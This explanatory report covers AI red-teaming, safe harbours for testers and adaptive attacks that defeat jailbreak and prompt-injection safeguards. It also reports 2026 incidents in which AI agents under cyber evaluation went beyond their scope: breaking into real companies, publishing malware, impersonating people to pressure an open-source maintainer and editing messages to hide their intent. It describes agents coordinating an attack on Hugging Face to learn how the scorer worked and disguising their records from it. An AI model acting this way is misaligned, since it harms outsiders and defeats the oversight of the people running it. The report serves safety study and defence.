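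According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code also requires developers to check the security of their networks and premises through frequent red-teaming. A thief who copied the model's weights could run it without any of the developer's filters. A developer may therefore need one team to test the model with prompts and another to try to enter the room where it runs.

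In 2025, AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. A developer following them first states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must withstand. The developer then collects evidence, including red-teaming results, plans how to check the safeguards again after release, and argues that the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Nuclear regulators also define the attacker before they test the guards.

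US guidance is voluntary. NIST has a general framework for managing AI risks and a companion document on generative AI, which notes that red-teaming results depend on the team's background and expertise. *AI Red Teaming*, from CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, treats the practice as one part of ordinary software testing, as Sinha and colleagues do. It also defines AI red-teaming as third-party evaluation, which excludes much of what AI companies call red-teaming because their own employees do it.

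### Permission for outsiders

Unlike a hired red team, many people who find flaws in AI systems have no contract. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state published in June 2025, gives three reasons to involve them. Thousands are willing to help, far more than any company could employ. They come from more varied backgrounds than developers do, and they have no commercial ties to the company. The report also says that they need access to the models and the developers' permission.

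Permission can be hard to get. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, but none replied, so they didn't test those models. They also had to skip some models with published weights because the licences forbid this kind of testing. They tested one commercial family of models, which they had authority to test, and five open models that were mostly small.

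Others may test without permission and risk the consequences. Someone who types strange requests into a public chatbot has the same access as everyone else, so it's often doubtful whether computer-crime law applies. But the company's terms may forbid the requests, and the company can close the account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, accused AI companies of discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening such bans. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for a *safe harbour*, a promise that people who test in good faith won't be punished for it.

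Many companies already make that promise for security research, and the US Department of Justice has made a similar one about prosecutions. But it can be hard to tell what counts as security. IBM's policy (2025) protects good-faith testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", and OpenAI invites reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws". Getting the ferry assistant to reveal bookings would expose a security flaw, but showing that a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves might not, even though that finding could matter more. Copyright law adds another risk in the United States because its exemptions for research on protected systems are limited, according to *FLARE-AI*.

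In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other firms, announced a safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reports that it covers AI safety and unintended behaviour that can affect security. It seems to close part of the gap, but it helps a researcher only if the company whose system she is testing has adopted it. HackerOne's older policy for security research advises researchers to ask before doing anything that seems borderline.

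*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that a law should protect testers from lawsuits and account bans, since either can end a project. To qualify, testers would have to work under disclosed rules of engagement and show afterwards that they had met the conditions. Even without a law, developers can publish what testing they permit, accept reports about many kinds of harm, and promise not to retaliate against people who find problems.

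Signatories to the EU code already make a similar commitment not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who respect certain limits, such as not misusing customers' data. They also agree not to delay publication for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. These commitments are stronger than those in most bug bounties, but they cover only evaluators of the most advanced models.

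Any such promise binds only the company that makes it. The ferry company can welcome attacks on its assistant, but the model runs on the developer's computers under the developer's terms. Iowa's courts had a similar problem when they hired testers to enter a building that belonged to the county. If the developer's software detects a burst of questions about explosives, it may suspend the ferry company's account and take the assistant offline during the holiday season. The ferry company should therefore get the developer's written consent before its own red team starts, and ask whether that consent covers outsiders before inviting them.

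## Do AI safeguards hold when the attacker adapts to them?

A filter's success against known attacks is poor evidence of how long it will hold against an attacker who adapts. The firm that supplies the ferry company's filter might advertise that it blocked 990 of 1,000 known attacks, but those attacks are all older than the filter, and the firm may have used some of them to train it. A fraudster who wants a £200 refund can try the assistant, see what the filter stops and change his message until one gets through.

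AI researchers have run into this problem for about a decade. Someone publishes a *safeguard*, a measure meant to stop misuse of an AI system, and reports good results against old attacks. Someone else then designs an attack adapted to that safeguard and usually beats it.

The pattern first became obvious with defences against images that fool image-recognition systems. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine such defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and got past six completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and three colleagues broke thirteen more, whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks that were too weak, perhaps because an inventor has little reason to keep attacking a defence that seems to hold.

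### Twelve defences for language models

Carlini and Tramèr later helped repeat the exercise on language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some give the model extra instructions, and others train it on examples of attacks. The rest use a separate detector or a check kept secret from the attacker. For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work. They usually used software that repeatedly proposes an attack, measures how well it worked and tries to improve it, and they gave this software plenty of computing power.

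| Defence | What it does | Success of older attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after any untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Uses a hidden test to check whether a text changes the model's behaviour | Near zero | Every case tried |

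The other eight did little better. Circuit Breakers, which also relies on training, failed against 100% of the adaptive attacks. Three of the four detectors missed more than 90%, and the best, PIGuard, missed 71%.

Tests of a defence called MELON, which runs each task twice and compares what the model does, also measured how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking software had no information about MELON, and 95% when it had full details of how MELON worked. Kerckhoffs's principle is to assume the attacker knows how the defence works, so the company should rely on the 95% figure, though the attack usually succeeded even without those details.

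Human attackers did better than software. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who found a way past every defence they faced. On a set of cases that both attempted, the software succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison slightly favours the participants, since only one of them had to succeed in each case, but it is still a good reason not to rely on automated tests alone.

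The results don't show how much effort a real attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to learn whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break, so they assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power. When attacking detectors, the software could also see how suspicious the detector rated each attempt, which a customer of the ferry company normally couldn't. The researchers still think detectors are worth having because these stop some careless or unskilled attackers.

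### One bad answer, or a method that always works?

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a public competition to attack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a database. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. An attack succeeded if the agent broke one of its stated rules, for instance by showing one patient another's medical records. AI judges marked the attempts, and participants could appeal to human experts.

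Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and just over 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The average success rate by session was 12.7%. By model it was 100%, because participants repeatedly got every model to take every kind of forbidden action they were asked to elicit. Someone could therefore truthfully report either that the agents resisted about 97% of attacks or that every agent failed.

Attacks typed into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, while those hidden in material the agent read, such as a document or web page, succeeded in 27.1%. This difference is particularly relevant to the ferry company because its assistant reads email from strangers.

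A single broken rule can be serious when an AI agent can move money or reveal records. It matters less when the danger is a novice learning to make a weapon, because the novice needs many detailed answers, all of them correct. The AI developer Anthropic therefore tests for *universal jailbreaks*, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a field.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large test of the classifiers it is named after, which are AI filters that check both what a user asks and what the model replies. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. It then invited 405 people to attack a model protected by the filters, and about 183 took an active part. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear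 weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 a report. They submitted 113 reports and spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, though the true figure could be as low as about 3,200.

An AI judge compared each answer with what a model without safeguards would have given. The verdict depends heavily on the threshold chosen.

| What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|
| One question answered in at least half the detail | Every question fell, the hardest in 4 reports and the easiest in more than 30 |
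| More than six of the ten questions, in at least half the detail | 9 reports |
| All ten questions, in at least half the detail | No report |
| More than five questions, in similar detail | No report |

The safeguard failed on all ten questions by the standard in the first row, but by the standard in the last row, nobody came close to turning the model into one without safeguards.

Sharma and colleagues use a simplified calculation to explain why they prefer the stricter standard. Suppose a weapon takes ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one, the rate their most successful participant achieved. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak defeats this protection because a method that works on one step will probably work on the rest, so the steps are no longer independent.

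The scores may overstate what the attackers obtained, because the most successful participants mainly exploited the marking scheme, and some answers earned points without being very useful. The scores may also understate what attackers could have obtained, because the programme paid out as soon as an answer reached half the detail, which gave participants little reason to look for anything better.

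One report did seem to answer all ten questions. Anthropic found that the filter had correctly flagged the dangerous text, but a software error had then let the participant see a little more of the reply, so it didn't count the report as a failure of the classifiers. That is fair in a test of the classifiers, but in a test of the whole product it should probably count, because an attacker benefits whichever part fails.

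The filters also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a commercial model. A filter can stop every attack if it refuses every request. Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, but they tested it against a fixed set of attacks, not against people trying to beat it.

### The successor

Anthropic then had people attack four later versions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counted a *high-risk vulnerability* whenever a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail.

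| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design, with separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads the answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheap filter that passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Production system, which also uses signals from inside the model | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

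Four of the thirteen attacks on the previous design got answers to all eight questions, but no attack on the production system did. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Testers had found one faster on each of the other systems. The production system refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic hadn't achieved the result by turning customers away.

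The table shows less progress than it seems to, because the counts are so small. If high-risk vulnerabilities turn up at random at a steady rate, testers would still find one or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time if the production system were no better than the two-filter system above it in the table, and about 12% of the time if it were no better than the previous design. The production system is probably stronger than the previous design, but the count is hardly evidence that it is stronger than the two-filter system.

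The two-filter system also shows that a large number of failed attempts can miss a weakness. In 569,000 attempts, nobody in the paid programme found a way to get all eight answers in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

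### A hundred attempts, or a hundred accounts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% over a hundred attempts and 95% over three hundred. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts will therefore probably fail against an attacker who spends an afternoon trying.

The agent competition provides some evidence of this effect. Its organisers selected 4,700 attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which hadn't been in the competition. One attempt made a model misbehave in 20% to 60% of cases, depending on the model, and ten attempts did so in nearly all cases for most models. If every case had a 20% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts would succeed in 89% of cases. These attacks had already worked at least once, so an attacker starting without them would have a lower success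 rate at first.

The 63% is too low for an attacker who learns from each refusal. It also assumes that nobody intervenes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists detecting and banning malicious users among the safeguards that companies may use. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt has a probability b of getting the account banned, the chance that the attacker succeeds before losing the account is:

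P(success before a ban) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × b)

For an attack that works 1% of the time, this gives:

| Chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban | Chance of success with one account | Accounts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9% | 8 |
| 50% | 2% | 35 |
| 100% | 1% | 69 |

Bans stop the attacker from making unlimited attempts with one account, so his progress depends on how easily he can get new ones. Getting 35 accounts is a nuisance if each needs only a new email address, but if the company checks passports or bank cards, it may be impossible, at least for someone working alone.

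Companies can't simply ban everyone a filter stops, because filters also stop honest users. A biology student who sends 1,000 messages a year to a system that wrongly refuses 0.05% of them at random has a 39% chance of at least one refusal, so a company that banned people at the first refusal would lose many good customers. If it waited for the third, her risk of a ban would fall to about 1.4%, but the attacker would get three attempts per account and would need 23 accounts instead of 69 for an even chance of success.

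Most published tests don't ban attackers who are caught. Sharma and colleagues counted participants as active only if the filters had blocked them at least three times, so people clearly carried on after being caught. Without bans, testers get more attempts than a closely watched attacker would, and the results may make a safeguard with good monitoring look worse than it is. But bans don't help when a developer has published the model's weights, and they don't stop an attacker from practising on other models. In the agent competition, an attack that worked on one model often worked on others, especially if the first model was hard to break.

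Persistence helps an attacker most when he can tell that he has succeeded. A fraudster sees the refund arrive, but a novice who wants to make a poison can't easily check whether a plausible answer is correct. The participants in Anthropic's first test had an advantage over the novice, because they usually got one round of feedback on which answers had passed and could then try again.

### What does it cost to break a safeguard?

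If most safeguards can be broken, it may be more useful to measure how much work that takes. AISI does this by timing its own experts. They needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, in another released six months later. They used an already public flaw to break the first model but had to invent a new attack for the second, which AISI expects would have taken a novice far longer.

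Those figures compare only two models on one subject, which companies defend better than most. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of AISI's red team says that some developers' latest models take about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. On subjects that a developer has worked on less, the same team may need only ten minutes. AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. Safeguards seem to improve when a company spends money on them, not as a by-product of more capable models.

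AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its report, which deals with models released up to October 2025. In 2026, its team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can find jailbreaks, hours of expert time may no longer be a good measure of the effort an attack takes, and the price of computing will matter more.

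The research non-profit FAR.AI estimates the cost in dollars. In July, it compared four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the team collected more than 60 publicly known techniques and ran 1,000 random combinations of them against each model, followed by 500 that experts helped put together. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the dangerous requests in one field, such as biology or hacking.

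| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The random attacks succeeded 63 times against Grok and 18 times against Gemini. The experts' attacks succeeded 385 and 231 times, although there were only half as many of them. A test with random attacks alone would have made both models look much safer.

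The team used only techniques that the developers could have read about, so this was not an adaptive test. Failing it means that a model has a serious problem, but a model that passes may still be vulnerable to a new attack. The $14,200 is what the search would have cost without finding anything, so it sets no upper limit on the cost of a successful attack. The two clean results here are therefore consistent with AISI's record of breaking everything it tests.

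### Do safeguards have to be unbreakable?

One reading of this record is that all safeguards eventually fail, so nobody should rely on them. Nasr and colleagues come close to this view. They apply the standard of cryptography, where breaking a good cipher would take more computing power than anyone has. They don't think inventors should call a defence robust if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day.

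The other reading treats safeguards more like safes, which laboratories rate by how many minutes they resist attack. A safe rated for 15 minutes has not failed if a burglar can open it in an hour. On this view, the rise from ten minutes to seven hours is progress. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, seems to have moved towards this view. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes him as fairly pessimistic about such defences until recently.

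A safe rated to resist attack for a certain number of minutes is useful only if somebody arrives within that time. For an AI system, that person might be a company employee who notices the attempts and closes the account. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the best models also create a longer delay, an "adaptation buffer". Other developers will eventually be able to build equally capable models cheaply, and some won't protect them. The buffer is valuable only if governments and companies use the time before then to prepare for what those models can do.

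Attackers can reuse a universal jailbreak, whereas a burglar has to cut open each safe separately. Once someone publishes the jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes until the developer repairs the flaw. A safeguard that takes seven hours of expert work to break therefore protects a model much better if the developer can repair the flaw within a day than if the repair takes a month.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a system for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it scores a jailbreak from zero to three on how hard it is to find and, separately, on how easy it is to use. Two more scores cover how many kinds of task the jailbreak unlocks and how much it adds to what an attacker could already do. The last score carries the most weight, so a jailbreak that is easy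 to find still rates low if it gives the attacker nothing new. The draft deals with cyberattacks, but the same distinctions would be useful for other kinds of misuse.

Attackers can also choose which model to target, and they have little reason to spend $14,200 on one if another will do the same job for $58. For a given kind of harm, society is only as well protected as the model that is cheapest to break among those that can help with it, much as the depot is only as secure as its weakest route. A developer can still reasonably care about the cost of breaking its own model, since that model may be the only one good enough for the most dangerous tasks.

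How much time and money an attack takes seems the better measure for most decisions, because it can show improvement and because real attackers have limited amounts of both. But nobody has yet standardised this measure for AI safeguards, as laboratories have for safes. Anthropic's 30 hours, AISI's seven hours and FAR.AI's $14,200 come from different testers, questions and definitions of success, so a buyer can't use them to rank models.

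The ferry company can use the measure in a rougher way. Suppose an expert who charges £100 an hour needs seven hours to make the assistant pay out a false refund of £200. The attack costs him £700, so he makes a profit only from the fourth refund onwards. The company could pay for a stronger filter that takes twenty hours to beat. It could also have its ordinary software hold back the third unusual refund in a week until a member of staff has looked at it, which would work however the fraudster had persuaded the model.

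## What happens when the attacker in a test is an AI agent?

The ferry company's red team attacks an AI system, but AI developers also run tests in which an AI system is the attacker. Before releasing a new model, they want to know what it could do for a criminal. The usual exercise is *capture the flag*, in which testers hide a piece of secret text, the flag, on a practice machine and an AI agent has to break in and retrieve it. A *cyber range* is a larger version, in which the agent works its way through a simulated company network.

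Testers often switch off the filters that normally block hacking. If they left them on, they would learn how well the filters work, but not what a criminal who got past them could do with the model. They also repeat the tests many times. Anthropic started with 40 challenges in February 2025, and when it reviewed its records in July 2026, it had 141,006 runs to check.

A human red team reads and signs the rules of engagement, but an agent is limited only by its *prompt*, the written instructions for the task, and its *sandbox*, an isolated environment that should prevent it from reaching anything else. The prompt is like the records office's rule against entering the accountant's rooms, and the sandbox is like a lock on the accountant's door. Testers depend heavily on these two limits when the filters are off.

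### Four tests that reached real systems

In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents under test had attacked outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and OpenAI (2026) describe tests that Irregular, a security firm, ran on their models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers one of the institute's own tests. The largest attack, summarised in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), began inside OpenAI and hit Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

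| Test | Limits in the prompt | Internet access | Who noticed | Whom the testers told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular, from April | A statement that there was no internet access, but no limit on where to look for the flag | Open by mistake | Anthropic, in a review that began on 23 July | Irregular and the victims on 27 July, though one victim had not responded by the 30th |
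| An OpenAI model at Irregular | A statement that there was no internet access | Open by mistake | Irregular | OpenAI on 29 July, and the affected outsiders |
| AISI's cyber ranges, 25 to 28 July | A list of networks to attack and systems to avoid, but nothing about how to use the internet | Open on purpose | AISI's security team, on 28 July | GitHub, the users whom the agents had contacted, and OpenAI on 3 August |
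| OpenAI's own test, July | An instruction to use one specified flaw in the target | Closed, but the agents broke through | Hugging Face, which announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI on 19 July | Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

### The open connection at Irregular

The agents in Irregular's tests were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but they weren't forbidden to use it. The statement was false because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. An agent that believed it had good reason to treat everything it found as part of the exercise, especially since practice networks deliberately include realistic details.

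In Anthropic's most serious case, Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real web address. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated company, so in four runs it broke into the real one. It took passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the reasoning it wrote out as it worked shows that it eventually recognised the company was real. It continued anyway, in two cases reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise.

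A newer model, Mythos 5, published malicious software in a public registry. It stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers, one of them at a security company whose systems the model then entered. Early in the run, Mythos had written that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

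The third model, which Anthropic used only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. That seems right about the open connection and about most of what the models did while they treated the prompt as true, but it poorly describes the four runs in which Opus continued. Anthropic finds some hope in its latest model, which stopped, though only after breaking in, but warns that three incidents in three different scenarios don't make a controlled comparison.

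Only six of the 141,006 runs went wrong, or about one in 23,500. A human tester who went wrong that rarely would probably never do so in a career. Anthropic ran so many tests that the same rate led to three break-ins. The two victims it reached hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic itself looked only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

In OpenAI's case at Irregular, the name of an invented target also matched a real web address, and the model broke into the site. Irregular has told OpenAI about related incidents involving other laboratories' models in the same environment, so one supplier's mistake affected several developers.

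### Open on purpose at AISI

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, then posed as several invented people to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The volunteer, who like Dallas County had never agreed to take part in a test, refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that the outcome depended on people being alert.

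It is harder to say whether the agent disregarded a limit. The prompt listed the networks it could attack, and a stranger's project was not one of them. But according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that read AISI's technical report, nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI says it hadn't been clear that trained models needed such a rule. A human tester with the same list wouldn't have needed one, because almost anyone would understand that permission to attack a practice network doesn't extend to deceiving bystanders.

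A faulty prompt also contributed by leading the agent, in some runs, to believe that the task had no solution within the scope. But agents also went out of scope in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and describes the evidence as mixed.

The counts imply that 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went out of scope, compared with 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But these runs weren't independent. One agent left public notes and working accounts for others, and later agents found and used them. The Sol run that went out of scope also involved a login token left behind by another developer's agent. Without the notes, accounts and token, fewer than ten runs might have gone out of scope.

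### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI enforced its limits in the July test more firmly than the other testers did, yet its agents went furthest past their limits. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately, but they could install software from a shared internal store. By exploiting weaknesses in that store, some previously unknown, they found ways to exchange messages and then to reach the internet.

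About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

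Unlike the agents at Irregular, these agents had little reason to think that their target was in scope. METR found that they often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and it found none that had concluded otherwise. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. In July, before METR's findings, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the agents might not have considered the work cheating.

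METR checked this point in only 10 to 30 transcripts. It relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read them, and it can't rule out that Sol misled it. The agents' own words are stronger evidence than Sol's summaries, and OpenAI has published similar passages.

The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scoring software would check how they had got them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how the flags were produced, so the attack couldn't have raised their scores.

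Many of the 898 tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When a bank's red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a leg-up. The ExploitGym agents had no such help and rarely gave up, so those with impossible tasks kept looking for another way to pass.

### Why nobody stopped it sooner

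OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and others reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, noticed the message board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that someone had taken control of it. They made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response still didn't know about the message board or why it mattered.

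In an ordinary no-notice test, once the control team has confirmed that the red team caused the alarm, it makes sense to let the attack continue as long as the red team is following its rules. On 27 June, knowing that the activity came from a test should have worried OpenAI's staff, because the agents were doing something that the test didn't allow.

Hugging Face had no control team and no list of the machines the attack would come from. It discovered a break-in and announced it without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files its agents had stored elsewhere.

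### What a human tester would have done

Human testers know a great deal that isn't in their instructions, such as what year it is, who hired them and roughly what the client owns. The AI agent Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish its software. It thought this required a phone number, and tried several ways of getting money to pay for one before finding a free email service. Anthropic thinks a person would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just a test.

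Human testers also risk arrest. Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn spent most of a day in custody after entering a courthouse that they believed their client could let them enter. A tester who knows about their case has a strong reason to check who owns a building. An agent can't be arrested, so any legal risk falls on the people and companies that run it, and they can't respond to it during the test unless they are watching.

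A human tester who is unsure can telephone the client. METR searched its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person to what other agents were doing. It found between three and six, none of which tried to do so. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." Some asked the other agents instead. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as authorisation, although the second had no authority to give it.

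A few agents left the message board because they considered the hacking unethical, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. METR found that such objections rarely changed what agents did.

Testers could give agents a command that pauses the run and asks a person a question. Answering the questions would take a lot of staff. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and if 1% of 20,000 agents asked a question, staff would have to answer 200. But many of the questions would probably be about the same impossible tasks, so the testers would learn which tasks to remove.

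### Changes to the tests

All three organisations halted the tests concerned. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day its review began, and AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert. According to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, Anthropic also paused AI training. OpenAI said, while preparing its next model, GPT-6 Astra, that it had paused some of its training too and had restarted its largest run on 28 August under new safety requirements.

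Clearer instructions are the easiest remedy. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. In preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, OpenAI's models attacked out-of-scope systems less than a hundredth as often when OpenAI gave them the instructions and surrounding software from one of its commercial products. Clearer instructions needn't spoil the measurement, because testers can tell an agent to stay in bounds without switching the hacking filters back on. But a hundredfold reduction applied to the 700 agents would still leave seven, and hundreds of others can use what one agent discovers.

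The testers are therefore also strengthening the sandbox. OpenAI now puts two separate layers of network isolation around risky workloads and is developing tools that use its own models to attack them regularly. AISI will require its staff to justify internet access for each test and check that the agents can solve the task by the intended route. Irregular paused its tests and added safeguards. It has since published *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation that includes attacks on current commercial software, which suggests that its testing has resumed.

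AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent's action during a test. OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in trial-and-error training or in evaluations. If the software raises a severe alarm, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the staff who investigated on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the run continue.

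OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident. The agents had experimented with disguising their records from the scorer, so a future model might also try to hide its intentions from a monitor.

### Do the remedies work?

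OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Its safety overview describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

Independent tests are less encouraging, because in them Astra went beyond its scope and attempted supply-chain attacks against people who maintain open-source projects. Such attacks tamper with software that others rely on. Gooding reports these results in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* and finds something "unintentionally comical" in OpenAI's comparison of the two models.

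Both accounts could be true. OpenAI's comparison drew partly on its employees' ordinary programming tasks, which may be a poor guide to how a model behaves when someone tells it to hack. A model can also stray less often than its predecessor without stopping altogether. The attempted attacks are a good reason for anyone who runs hacking tests not to rely on the model's own restraint.

Outside investigators have had little chance to judge the other remedies. OpenAI let METR and Redwood spend six days on its premises and gave them more than a thousand transcripts. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says the report notes any removal that was important to the conclusions. The main restriction was that OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out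 the warnings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The review also didn't assess whether OpenAI's remedies would work.

The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover that question and to trace misbehaviour back to the training that caused it. Such an investigation could take months. Anthropic and AISI have asked METR to review their incidents.

Showing that incidents have become rarer will also take a long time. Suppose Anthropic wants to show, at the 95% confidence level, that its agents now stray less than once in 23,500 runs, the rate it found in July. Dividing 3 by the number of runs without an incident gives the approximate upper limit on the rate, so it would need about 70,500 such runs. To show that the rate had fallen to a tenth of that, it would need about 705,000, and the models would probably change several times before it finished.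 Testers can learn faster by planting decoys just outside the sandbox, such as a fake company with a weak password, and counting how many agents attack them.
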